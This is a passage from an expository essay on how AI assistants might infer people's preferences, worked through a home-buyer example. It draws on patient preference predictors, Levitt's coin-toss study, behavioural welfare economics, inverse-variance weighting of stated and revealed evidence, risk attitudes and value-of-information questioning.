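Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient has left relevant statements and unhelpful if she hasn't. If she once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family and doctors should read that message themselves. They could then see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, information that a model loses when it trains on the words. Without such statements, the model will fill the gap with patterns from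 the general population while still sounding like her. It might guess that she would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds a patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and context.

The dilemma seems too sharp, because there are many weak clues between a plain statement and no evidence, such as how a patient spoke about her mother's last illness. No single clue settles the question, but together they might shift the odds, and the hierarchical model gives a principled way to combine them. Marchegiani sets such cases aside by counting only a patient's own expressed beliefs and commitments as individual evidence. But she is right that families need to know where a prediction comes from. In the home buyer's case, the weight w shows that 80% of the estimate comes from other people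 after one answer. A language model doesn't normally give such a figure, and it can sound equally sure whether 20% or 90% of its estimate comes from other people.

These predictions are also hard to check, for much the same reason that a home buyer gets no corrective feedback. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can ask an unconscious patient. The patient may die without ever confirming the decision, or may have changed by the time she recovers. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers about imagined situations, and those answers can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If that is right, even a perfect record of what a patient once said would often differ from what she would say later.

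Language models seem to be better at describing groups than individuals. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of imaginary life stories to a large sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer. The stories differed in income, length of life, work, family and much else. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by picking the life that most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that picks the first life will match a random person 70% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's favourite in 86 to 92% of pairs. They say they cannot establish whether it could reveal the preferences of a specific individual.

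Language models made to imitate particular people did less well in a study from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), predicting fewer than 60% of those people's choices. The people also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes the original more popular, but their digital twins did not. That is a failure of prediction, but it may not be a drawback for an assistant trying to serve considered preferences, because few people would want to choose a house that way.

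A model like GPT-5.4 could therefore supply a rough group average when the assistant has no data on similar buyers. But the Americans in that study were choosing between imagined lives. Pooling their answers gives a better estimate of what people think they would like, but the home buyer also needs to know what people like after they have chosen.

### Asking someone who has been there

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether another person's experience predicts enjoyment better than imagination does. Undergraduates predicted how they would feel about a five-minute speed date or an evaluation by their peers. Some learned about the event itself, while others learned only how another undergraduate had reacted to it. The second group's predictions were more accurate. Yet both participants and independent judges believed that information about the event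 would be more useful.

People are reluctant to give up their own forecasts. Time reported that people still preferred their own predictions to advice from others, even after seeing how poor those predictions were.

The experiments were small, with 25 students in the first and 88 in the second, the experiences were short, and the person reporting was a fellow student who had reacted to the same event. A colleague who bought in another suburb three years ago is a much looser match for the home buyer. She would do better to find someone who lives on the street she is considering and drives to her part of town at eight in the morning. That person's account of the drive in November is probably a better guide than anything she can imagine from the listing, because it includes the roadworks and school traffic she would not think to imagine.

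A single neighbour may be unusually patient or unusually irritable, so it is better to ask several. But people also make errors in hindsight, mostly in the same direction, so asking more neighbours won't remove them.

### Why owners tend to approve of what they bought

People who made a choice differ from people who didn't. Suppose 100 buyers look at distant houses, and 40 of them don't mind driving while 60 do. Thirty of the buyers who don't mind driving buy a distant house, as do ten of those who mind. In a distant house, 90% of people who don't mind driving end up happy, compared with 30% of people who do. A survey of the 40 owners would find 30 of them, or 75%, happy, but if all 100 buyers had bought distant houses, only 54% would be. A buyer who minds driving has a 30% chance of being happy in one.

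The survey will show an even higher share of happy owners if some unhappy owners have already moved away. If five of the ten have sold before the survey, 86% of the remaining owners will be happy.

An assistant can correct for part of this by grouping owners according to how they felt about driving before they bought. Those feelings need to be recorded at the time, because after three years of motorway driving an owner may say that she never minded it. Even then, researchers can't be sure they have recorded every difference that matters.

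Homeowners also have a motive to approve of their choice. Someone with a thirty-year mortgage would find it painful to conclude that she chose badly, and she can avoid that conclusion by focusing on something she likes, such as the garden. The assistant then learns more from her report about how she copes with a large commitment than about the house.

Adaptation is different, though it can produce the same survey answer. An owner who has got used to the drive truthfully says it no longer bothers her. The assistant would go wrong only if it applied her report to the first year too, or assumed that every buyer would adapt as she did. Whether a person's later approval of a choice should settle the matter is a question of values as well as evidence. To separate the time before owners adapted from the time after, the assistant could ask them how long the drive bothered them or, better, ask them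 several times over the months whether it still does.

Finally, owners can't compare their house with the one they turned down. When someone rates her home nine out of ten, she may be comparing it with the damp flat she left. Patients have the same difficulty. If Susan, who regretted her mastectomy, had never talked to the friend who chose differently, a survey would have counted her among the patients without regrets. Low regret after an operation may mean that patients chose well, or that few of them found out about the alternative.

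People who have experience with a decision do seem to have different preferences about it. *Personal End-of-Life Healthcare Preferences Among Bereaved Surrogates to People With Dementia* (Bloom and Siedlecki, 2025) compared 295 bereaved people who had made medical decisions for someone else with 697 people who hadn't. Those who had made such decisions were less likely to choose the most aggressive treatment for themselves in three imagined situations, including one about a feeding tube. They may have learned something from the experience that the others hadn't, but they may also have differed from the start or still have been grieving. A predictor trained mainly on people without this experience would recommend more aggressive treatment, and it isn't clear that this would be right.

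### Tossing a coin over a life decision

Researchers would ideally assign people to options at random to learn what the rejected option would have brought. They can't do that with marriages or jobs, but the economist Steven Levitt came close. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Over about a year, it recorded 22,511 usable tosses on questions ranging from growing a beard to leaving a partner. Levitt surveyed people again after two and six months.

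Many of them followed the coin toss. Those assigned a change by the toss were 25 percentage points more likely to report making one within two months than those assigned no change. For important decisions, such as quitting a job, the difference was 11 points.

People who made an important change were also about one point happier on a ten-point scale after six months. That comparison has the same flaw as the survey of homeowners, since people who make changes differ from people who don't. In this study, those who made changes were younger, less likely to be married, less educated and poorer.

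Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do. Chance alone had separated these two groups, so any difference in their later happiness should come from the coin. The effect of a change is then:

(difference in average happiness between heads and tails) ÷ (difference in the share who made a change)

For important decisions, people who got heads were about a quarter of a point happier after six months. Only about 11% of them had changed course because of the coin. If the whole gain came from those people, they gained about 2.2 points each, with a margin of error from roughly 0.9 to 3.4. There was no clear effect at two months, and none at either time for less important decisions.

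If people judged such close decisions well, those who changed and those who stayed should have done about equally well on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If he is right, an assistant that learned from their ordinary choices would mistake this caution for a preference for the lives they had.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Levitt discusses. Participants were mainly followers of his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. The estimate applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them. Levitt received 8,159 completed surveys at six months, and happy people who had made a change were especially likely to reply. He thinks this exaggerated the simple comparison between people who made a change and people who didn't by about 20%, but he found no sign that it distorted the comparison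 between heads and tails. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the choice, but Levitt suggests that leaving a decision to a coin might spare people some regret.

He checked for self-deception by asking friends and relatives how happy the participants were. The gap between participants who made a change and those who didn't was as large in these ratings as in the participants' own. This counts against the idea that participants had only convinced themselves they were happier, unless they had also convinced their friends and relatives.

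People's approval of a past decision only weakly predicts their happiness. For less important decisions, making a change raised people's belief that they had decided correctly by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but didn't detectably change their happiness. Self-justification would produce this pattern, although a decision such as starting a diet can be good without making anyone measurably happier. In the whole sample, approval of the decision at two months had a correlation of only 0.10 with happiness at six months, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So when an assistant collects reports from past buyers, asking whether they chose correctly is a poor substitute for asking how their days go.

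The experiment provides almost no evidence about choosing a house. Only 96 people tossed a coin to decide which house to buy, and 130 to choose a child's school. Levitt left both questions out of the happiness analysis because the two options differed from person to person. For people deciding whether to move at all, the coin had practically no influence on whether they had moved two months later, so the method could not estimate how moving affected their happiness.

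A similar experiment sometimes happens by accident in housing markets. When two families bid almost the same amount for a house, luck may largely decide who gets it. Both wanted the house enough to make an offer, but the losing family had to live somewhere else. By following many such pairs for a few years, researchers could estimate how the winners would have fared elsewhere, which they can't learn from a survey of satisfied owners.

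## How should conflicting evidence be weighed?

The home buyer's remark about her commute conflicts with her evening browsing. Ellis and Huang's test, which was to predict people's next decisions, can't show which is the better guide to choosing a house. An assistant can't weigh the two until it knows what they are supposed to be evidence of, and economists and philosophers disagree about this. Some would have it follow her choices, or only the choices that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Others would have it estimate what she would prefer after careful thought, or accept what she says because the decision is hers.

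### Following her choices

Economists usually judge what is good for a person by her choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is that her choices reveal her aims. The other is that her choices deserve respect because they are hers, whatever lies behind them. Bernheim and Rangel prefer the second. An adviser who accepts it never has to infer hidden wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is no obstacle.

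People's choices can contradict one another for reasons that nobody would defend. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. A student who fitted both medians would take $5 over a mug and also refuse $5 for one. An adviser couldn't tell from these choices whether the mug or the $5 is better for her.

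The problem is more basic for the home buyer, because she hasn't bought a house yet and her recorded choices are only about which listings to open. Following those choices would mean treating her as if she had already chosen between the houses.

### Following only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel's solution is to keep the choices that don't conflict. They call anything that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect its evaluation an *ancillary condition*, such as the order of the options or the time of day. Their rule is then:

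x is better than y if she never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition

The rule's rankings never form a cycle, so nobody could use them to drain someone's money through a series of supposed improvements, as Slovic's experimenter could with the two bets. The rule also never ranks an option that the person would choose from a set below another option in that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property can distinguish between more options.

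For the student with the mug, the rule ranks $10 above the mug and the mug above $2, but it doesn't rank the mug against $5. Bernheim and Rangel advise accepting that ambiguity. For the home buyer, the assistant could offer the same two houses twice, once with the photographs first and once with the travel times first. If she picks the nearer house both times, the rule ranks it higher. If she switches, the rule doesn't rank either house above the other.

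The obvious objection is that the buyer needs advice most when her choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel partly answer it by letting an analyst discard choices made when the person misunderstood her options. In their example, an American visitor to Britain steps into the road after looking only to the left. The visitor knows that traffic comes from the right but isn't attending to it, so stepping out is a poor guide to what the visitor wants. Similarly, if a simple test showed that the buyer had badly misjudged the drive when she saw the photographs first, the assistant could discard that choice and recommend the nearer house. But the recommendation would then depend on somebody's judgement about what counts as a misunderstanding.

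Bernheim and Rangel reject two shortcuts for avoiding that judgement. The first is to follow whatever the person chooses most often. But an analyst can add situations at will, and the person may think most clearly in the rarest one. The buyer may have looked at large houses on forty evenings and sat down with a map and a budget only once. The second shortcut is to ask her which of her choices should count. Her answer would be another choice, made under its own conditions, and might conflict with the rest.

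### Is there a true preference beneath the errors?

Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean according to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to reconstruct such choices *preference purification*. They describe a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model in which the patient misjudges probabilities and gives extra weight to losses, then removes both distortions and chooses according to the preferences that remain.

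Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose wishes are distorted by that person's psychology. In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but with perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is worth more, he can take whichever is more prominent, as Joe does, without any error of reasoning. Joe would then have no true preference that the cafeteria's director could discover. SuperReasoner might force himself to rank the two for consistency, but the ranking would be arbitrary, and it would be strange to say that Joe had held it all along.

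Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. Someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity, or of two otherwise identical loans, has made a mistake. But choosing between a garden and a shorter drive may be more like choosing between cake and fruit.

The dispute has continued. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences without assuming an inner rational agent, by appealing to whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than to how well she reasons. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that each approach rests on one of two principles, either that what is good for a person cannot depend on context or that the consumer is sovereign. Sugden (2021) argues that most of the field relies on an inner rational agent and that people's opportunities should come before their welfare. Bernheim (2021), in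 *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replies to Sugden and identifies limitations of this focus on opportunity. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives the criticism.

Opportunity seems a better standard for judging a housing market than for judging an adviser, because the buyer can already open every listing in the city and wants help choosing among them.

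Infante and colleagues are probably right that people need not have a complete ranking of their options behind their errors. But an assistant can try to estimate a considered preference without assuming such a ranking. It only has to suppose that certain facts, such as the length of the morning drive, would move a buyer choosing between two houses toward one of them. If she would still be undecided after learning those facts, the assistant should tell her that either house is a reasonable choice.

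### Accepting what she says because the decision is hers

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, discussed by Infante and colleagues, define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. In their view, rational persuasion respects that control, while exploiting flaws in her thinking reduces it, even when she benefits. An assistant that silently moved large houses up the list because it had inferred a taste for space could be criticized on these grounds, even if the inference was correct. On this view, the assistant should follow her remark about the commute because the decision is hers, even if people often describe their wants badly.

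One objection is that her statement may reflect the wording of the question as much as what she wants, as the lung cancer experiment showed. An assistant that chooses the wording and then defers to the answer is partly deferring to its own choice. Respecting a person's authority to decide also doesn't protect her from poor advice, since Susan agreed to her mastectomy.

The buyer's authority seems to settle who decides, but not what an adviser should tell her. The assistant can say that her browsing suggests she values a shorter commute less than she said, explain why, and leave the choice to her. To give that advice, it needs to estimate how much she values a shorter commute, and the most sensible thing to estimate is her considered preference. It shouldn't act on its estimate without telling her.

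### Combining two figures

Suppose the buyer is comparing two similar houses. One is ten minutes closer to her office and costs $100 more a month. The assistant needs to know how much a ten-minute shorter commute is worth to her each month. Call this amount w (here w no longer means the weight in the earlier model of similar buyers).

When the assistant asks, she says about $200. A choice model fitted to the prices and travel times of the listings she has opened gives $50. The assistant assigns her statement a standard deviation of $100, which means there is roughly a two in three chance that the true figure is within $100 of it. It assigns the browsing estimate a standard deviation of $50, because that estimate can average over many clicks.

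The standard method weights each figure by one over its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

estimate = (200/100² + 50/50²) ÷ (1/100² + 1/50²) = 80

The browsing gets four times as much weight as the statement, so the estimate is $80, with a standard deviation of about $45. The nearer house costs $100 more, so the assistant would advise against it.

This calculation assumes that each source is right on average. The browsing's standard deviation of $50 covers only chance variation, such as which listings came up that week. It leaves out any systematic bias, such as the effect of flattering photographs. Suppose the assistant thinks the browsing could easily be off by $100 for reasons of this kind, but doesn't know in which direction. It should then add the variance of the bias to the variance from chance:

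total variance of the browsing = 50² + 100² = 12,500

estimate = (200/10,000 + 50/12,500) ÷ (1/10,000 + 1/12,500) = 133

The estimate is now $133, with a standard deviation of about $75, and the nearer house is worth its price. The figures from the two sources are the same as before, and the assistant has changed only how much it trusts one of them.

If the assistant distrusted her statement instead, its advice would switch back. She might have said $200 because the assistant had just mentioned a house that cost $250 more, or because she didn't have to pay the amount she named.

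| Source with a possible bias (standard deviation $100) | Estimate of w | Standard deviation | Better house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $80 | $45 | Farther |
| Browsing | $133 | $75 | Nearer |
| Statement | $67 | $47 | Farther |
| Both | $108 | $88 | Nearer, just |

If her statement is unbiased, the advice changes when the standard deviation of the browsing's bias passes $50, so the assistant only needs to know whether the bias is likely to be larger or smaller than that. Even at $133, there is about a one in three chance that w is below $100, so it may be worth asking her another question.

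### Why more browsing doesn't help

More browsing data would reduce the chance variation but not the bias. If unlimited clicks still indicated $50, the estimate would fall only from $133 to $125.

*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem when researchers have one small experiment and many larger studies that may be biased. It builds on Gerber, Green and Kaplan's 2004 result that researchers who know nothing about the bias should give the larger studies no weight, however many there are. For the buyer, this would mean ignoring her browsing and using $200.

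Researchers can do better if they assume that the biases average out to zero across studies. Wu and colleagues find this hard to believe in general, and it is hard to believe for listings because photographs make most large houses look better than they are. Wu and colleagues also prove that estimating the average bias from the studies themselves does not solve the problem. The final estimate is the same as the experiment alone would give, but the calculated uncertainty shrinks, so researchers become more confident without learning anything.

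Their solution is to use calibration cases, where the right answer is known in advance, usually because the true effect is zero. A listings site could create such cases by showing similar buyers the same house with either flattering or plain photographs. Any difference in clicks would then come from the photographs. Suppose these tests suggested that browsing understates w by $60 on average, with a standard deviation of $40. The assistant would raise the browsing figure from $50 to $110 and give it a variance of 50² + 40², or 4,100. Combining this with her statement gives an estimate of $136, with a standard deviation of $54. This is close to the earlier figure but rather more certain.

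Calibration works only if the bias in the test cases resembles the bias in the real ones. Tests with photographs would reveal nothing about a buyer who looks at large houses because she enjoys daydreaming.

The buyer's case is also harder than the statistical one because the assistant has no evidence that it knows to be unbiased, and calibrating her browsing does not fix this. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) covers the case of a noisy estimate that is known to be unbiased and a more precise one that may not be. The $133 figure depends on treating her statement as if it were an experiment, which is generous given how easily wording changes people's answers.

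The formula also assumes that w exists. If Infante and colleagues are right, she may have no settled rate for trading minutes against dollars. Part of the $75 would then come from her not having settled on a rate rather than from the assistant not knowing it, and further questions might not reduce that part.

### Using statements to learn what kind of person she is

People's statements about what they would choose can be useful even if we don't take the stated probabilities literally. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, give the example of two job-seekers who say how likely they are to accept various jobs. One says 90% for every job, while the other says 90% when the wage is high and 10% when it is low. Both may exaggerate how willing they are to work, but the second clearly cares more about pay. Méango and colleagues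 use such patterns to compare the actual choices of similar people. They assume that the same personal traits drive both the answers and the choices, but not that people choose as they said they would.

The method has been applied to an American survey that asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good or if it were poor. Two years later, the survey recorded their health and whether they were working. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices showed a smaller effect, and it was weaker for those nearer retirement than for people in their fifties. Combining the two sources gave results close to those from actual choices. If the method's assumptions hold, people had overstated how much poor health would change their plans.

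The assistant could ask the home buyer what she would pay to save five, ten and twenty minutes. If she says $200 each time, she is probably expressing a general dislike of commuting, and her answers are weak evidence about w. If she says $100, $200 and $350, she seems to be thinking about the time itself, though all three figures may still be too high. However, Méango and colleagues study what people would do, and their results don't show what people would want on reflection.

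### What should change the weights

The formula doesn't supply the bias terms, so the assistant has to judge them from how each piece of evidence arose. One factor is whether the person deliberated. Beshears and colleagues describe a firm that required new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. The enrolment rate fell between the rates under the two defaults, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. Because employees had to decide actively, their choices were less likely to reflect inertia. By the same reasoning, a travel-time filter that the buyer set herself deserves more weight than a search radius that the website set for her.

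Words and actions can also differ because acting takes effort. At another company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none of them did. Doing nothing is weak evidence of a preference, so the workers' statements seem the better guide to what they wanted, even though they were bad predictions of what the workers would do.

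High stakes mainly reduce random error, which justifies assigning a booked viewing a smaller standard deviation than a click, but not a smaller bias term.

Relevant experience is more likely to reduce bias. If the buyer has driven to work from the distant suburb every day for a month, her statements and choices about the drive deserve more trust. A little information is a poor substitute. Beshears and colleagues report that a two-page survey explaining an employer's matching contributions failed to get workers to enrol, even though they could have withdrawn the extra money without penalty. An assistant that shows the buyer a travel time once shouldn't assume that her next choice is informed.

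Evidence should also count for more when it involves the same trade-off as the decision, which a click does not. If she already pays $60 a month for parking that saves her a ten-minute walk, that is much closer to evidence of w, although she may value avoiding a walk differently from avoiding a drive.

Finally, the assistant should ask who arranged the options. If sellers paid to put large houses at the top of the page, the assistant can predict the direction of the bias, so it should correct the figure from her browsing as well as widen its uncertainty. The assistant's own suggestions can distort her behaviour in the same way. If it has shown her mostly large houses since first inferring that she liked them, her later clicks partly reflect its own guess.

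Some influences affect both sources. After weeks of looking at handsome kitchens, the buyer may start to say that she wants one. Her words and clicks would then agree, but the assistant shouldn't count them as independent evidence. Beshears and colleagues suggest also asking people how confident they are. In one of their experiments, people who had chosen low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than people who had chosen high-fee ones.

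### How much risk does she want to take?

An assistant that knew w exactly would still have to advise her on gambles, such as whether to take a house now or hold out for a better one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and think they have an even chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate goes to the new restaurant, while Kate goes to the mediocre one, where she is certain of a table. They agree on the values and the probabilities but differ in their attitude to risk. Two home buyers could differ in the same way over whether to wait.

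Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a person's stated and revealed attitudes to risk from their deep attitudes. Deep attitudes are the ones that would best serve the person's underlying values and commitments, and they are similar to considered preferences.

The three can differ. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people made ten choices between a safer bet that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize rose from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. Someone who cared only about the average payment would switch to the riskier bet at the fifth choice. Across the conditions tested, between 56% and 81% of people were risk-averse, meaning that they gave up some average payment for greater certainty. People were more cautious when the payments were real, and only then did raising the stakes make them more cautious still. So a buyer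 who says she would happily take on an old house with a doubtful roof may be more cautious when her own deposit is at risk.

Different tests of risk attitudes also disagree about who is more cautious than whom. Asking people directly seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general, and the answers predicted their behaviour fairly well, including in experiments with real money. A single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation in what people reported about areas such as driving, health and money. But attitudes still vary from one area to another, so someone who always arrives late at the airport may be very careful with her pension.

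For these reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles. They suggest asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five broad classes. A travel assistant might get an average user to the airport three hours before an international flight, the most cautious six hours before and the boldest one hour before. It would then adjust to what each user does and says about travel, but it wouldn't apply what it learned to health or investments.

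This is sensible for flights because the assistant can correct a bad first guess on the next trip. A home-buying assistant gets almost no chance to correct itself, so more depends on the initial rating, which is also the roughest part of the method.

Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should copy a user's stated or revealed attitude to risk. The answer may depend on whether it acts as the user's proxy or as a tool whose makers set its level of caution. They set deep attitudes aside because these are the hardest to discover, and think that developers who want to respect deep attitudes would have to impose limits that the assistant doesn't learn from the user. However, the deep attitude seems to matter most for someone buying a home once a decade, because her habits with parking meters reveal little about whether she would risk losing her house.

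A self-rating of 7 out of 10 and a cautious driving record may both be accurate, each about a different kind of risk, so averaging them with the weighting formula wouldn't resolve the conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend questions that resemble the real decision, and such a question is easy to write for a mortgage. Suppose a variable-rate loan would save the buyer $100 a month on average compared with a fixed-rate loan, but cost $500 a month more in a bad year. The assistant can ask whether she could still make the payments in that year, and what she would give up to do so. If she would have to sell the house, she should probably take the fixed rate, despite her self-rating.

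## When should the assistant ask, and when should it hold back?

Asking the buyer how she would cope with a bad year is worthwhile because her answer could change which loan she takes. Many other questions would teach the assistant about her without changing its advice. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. It depends on the decision as well as on how much the assistant doesn't know.

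### What an answer is worth

For the two similar houses, the assistant estimated that a ten-minute shorter commute was worth w = $133 a month to her, with a standard deviation of $75. The nearer house costs $100 more a month, so recommending it has about a one in three chance of being wrong.

If w is really $60, she will overpay by $40 a month. When the recommendation is wrong, the average loss is about $49 a month. Learning w exactly would prevent that loss, so it is worth a third of $49, or about $16 a month. Over ten years, that comes to about $1,900 before discounting.

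The same figure comes from a general formula for choosing between two options when the uncertainty follows a bell curve:

value of learning w = s × φ(z) − g × (chance of being wrong)

Here s is the standard deviation, g is the gap between the estimate and the price, z is g divided by s, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the buyer, the formula gives 75 × 0.36 − 33 × 0.33, or about 16.

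The assistant could not learn w exactly from any real question. The table shows the value of less precise evidence whose errors are unrelated to those in the evidence the assistant already has.

| New evidence | Its standard deviation | Worth per month | Worth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another question like the first | $100 | $6 | $700 |
| A week of trial drives | $50 | $12 | $1,400 |
| Exact knowledge of w | $0 | $16 | $1,900 |

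The $50 figure for the trial drives is a guess, but even the weakest evidence in the table is worth far more than a few minutes of her time. That is rarely true when someone is choosing a film.

Now suppose that the nearer house costs $400 more a month instead of $100. The assistant is just as unsure about w, but w would have to be more than three standard deviations above the estimate to make the nearer house worth its price. Learning w exactly is now worth less than a cent a month. A question that could not change the choice is worth nothing, so an assistant that tries to find out as much as possible about her will waste many of its questions.

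### Choosing the next question

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used the value of information to choose which questions to ask pregnant women considering a prenatal test. The tests could detect Down's syndrome but carried a risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often recommended testing to all women over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about having a child with Down's syndrome and about miscarriage. The decision model contained 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

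The program starts with a probability distribution over how women in general value the outcomes. It asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution with the answer, and repeats. Each question is a choice between getting one outcome for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program stops when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a set threshold.

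Chajewska and colleagues tested this on the recorded values of 51 women. The program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average with the looser of two thresholds, depending on the woman's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one. On a scale where the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, the average loss under the looser threshold was at most 0.04, but the worst loss was 0.28. The stricter threshold cut the worst loss to 0.087. For a decision that a woman may face only once, the extra questions seem well worth asking, because a low average loss doesn't help the woman who gets the worst recommendation.

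The program took its answers from the women's records, so the test couldn't show whether real patients would tire or contradict themselves.

Chajewska and colleagues also show that, when a question asks whether a value lies above or below some figure, the best figure is one at which two courses of action are equally good. For the home buyer, that figure is $100. A reliable yes or no to "Is the shorter drive worth $100 a month to you?" would be worth the full $16, because her choice depends only on whether w is above or below $100. However, people answer least reliably when the two sides of a question seem about equally attractive, and $100 may be close to that point for her. In the prenatal test, the program's questions were usually well away from that point, so they were easier to answer.

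An assistant that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. Suppose the buyer could settle for a suburb that scores 0.6 for her, or choose one of four villages. One village would score 1 and the others 0, but the assistant has no idea which is the right one. Each village is either on the coast or inland and has either old or new houses, and no two share the same combination. If she says whether she wants the coast or inland, two villages remain, each with an expected score of 0.5. The suburb is still the better choice, so the question appears worthless. But if she also says whether she wants an old or new house, the assistant can identify the right village and raise her score from 0.6 to 1.

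Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives a larger example of this problem and proposes planning whole sequences of questions instead. The method assigns each question a penalty and allows for some wrong answers. It does most of the calculation in advance so that it can respond quickly during the conversation. Boutilier tested it only in preliminary simulations, where rough approximations sometimes made it ask nonsensical questions or get stuck in loops.

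The problem matters for home buying because an assistant may need several answers to learn that a buyer wants something unusual. If it judged each question separately, it could keep recommending the safe suburb to everyone.

### Questioning by language models

These early programs could ask only the kinds of question their designers had prepared, but language models can ask about anything and understand answers in ordinary words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants instead labelled examples or wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

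Its yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to be sure of the result for the bread. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Concrete cases also brought out exceptions people had not thought of. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The home buyer might similarly rule out every house over 35 minutes from work until the assistant showed her one beside a direct train line.

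A longer conversation may not produce the right kind of information. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and the study examined 25 decisions that involved their values. It concluded that such interviews reveal people's traits rather than the policies they use to decide. After an hour's talk, an assistant could know that the buyer is careful and close to her family, and still need to ask how many minutes of driving she would accept for a fourth bedroom.

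Recent systems have language models calculate the value of a question before asking it. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what a user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then considers possible answers to a question, works out how much each would improve its choice, and subtracts a penalty for taking the user's time. If no question's expected benefit exceeds its penalty, the model acts.

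Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse in a game with a high penalty for each question. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while a program that never asked anything would have scored 0. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diagnosing diseases than for guessing animals, though a correct diagnosis carried ten times the reward. This is worrying for important decisions, because a model that gives a wrong guess about what someone wants too high a probability will place too little value on asking.

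*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), describes a similar method that also accounts for the chance that users will correct a mistake afterwards. In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56 to 59% of these when it had examples of other users to learn from, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

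In a separate question-answering task, the method asked less when users could correct its answers, because a correction can provide as much information as a reply to a question. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and asked very few questions when set to reason harder.

An assistant could apply the same distinction within a single home search. The buyer can tell the assistant within a minute that a list of houses is poor, so it should usually send the list without asking questions first. An offer on a house is much harder to undo, so the assistant should ask more before advising her to make one.

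Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on users simulated by language models, and real buyers may be less patient and less clear about what they want. The method also looks only one question ahead, which makes it vulnerable to the problem Boutilier identified.

### How questions can mislead the person answering

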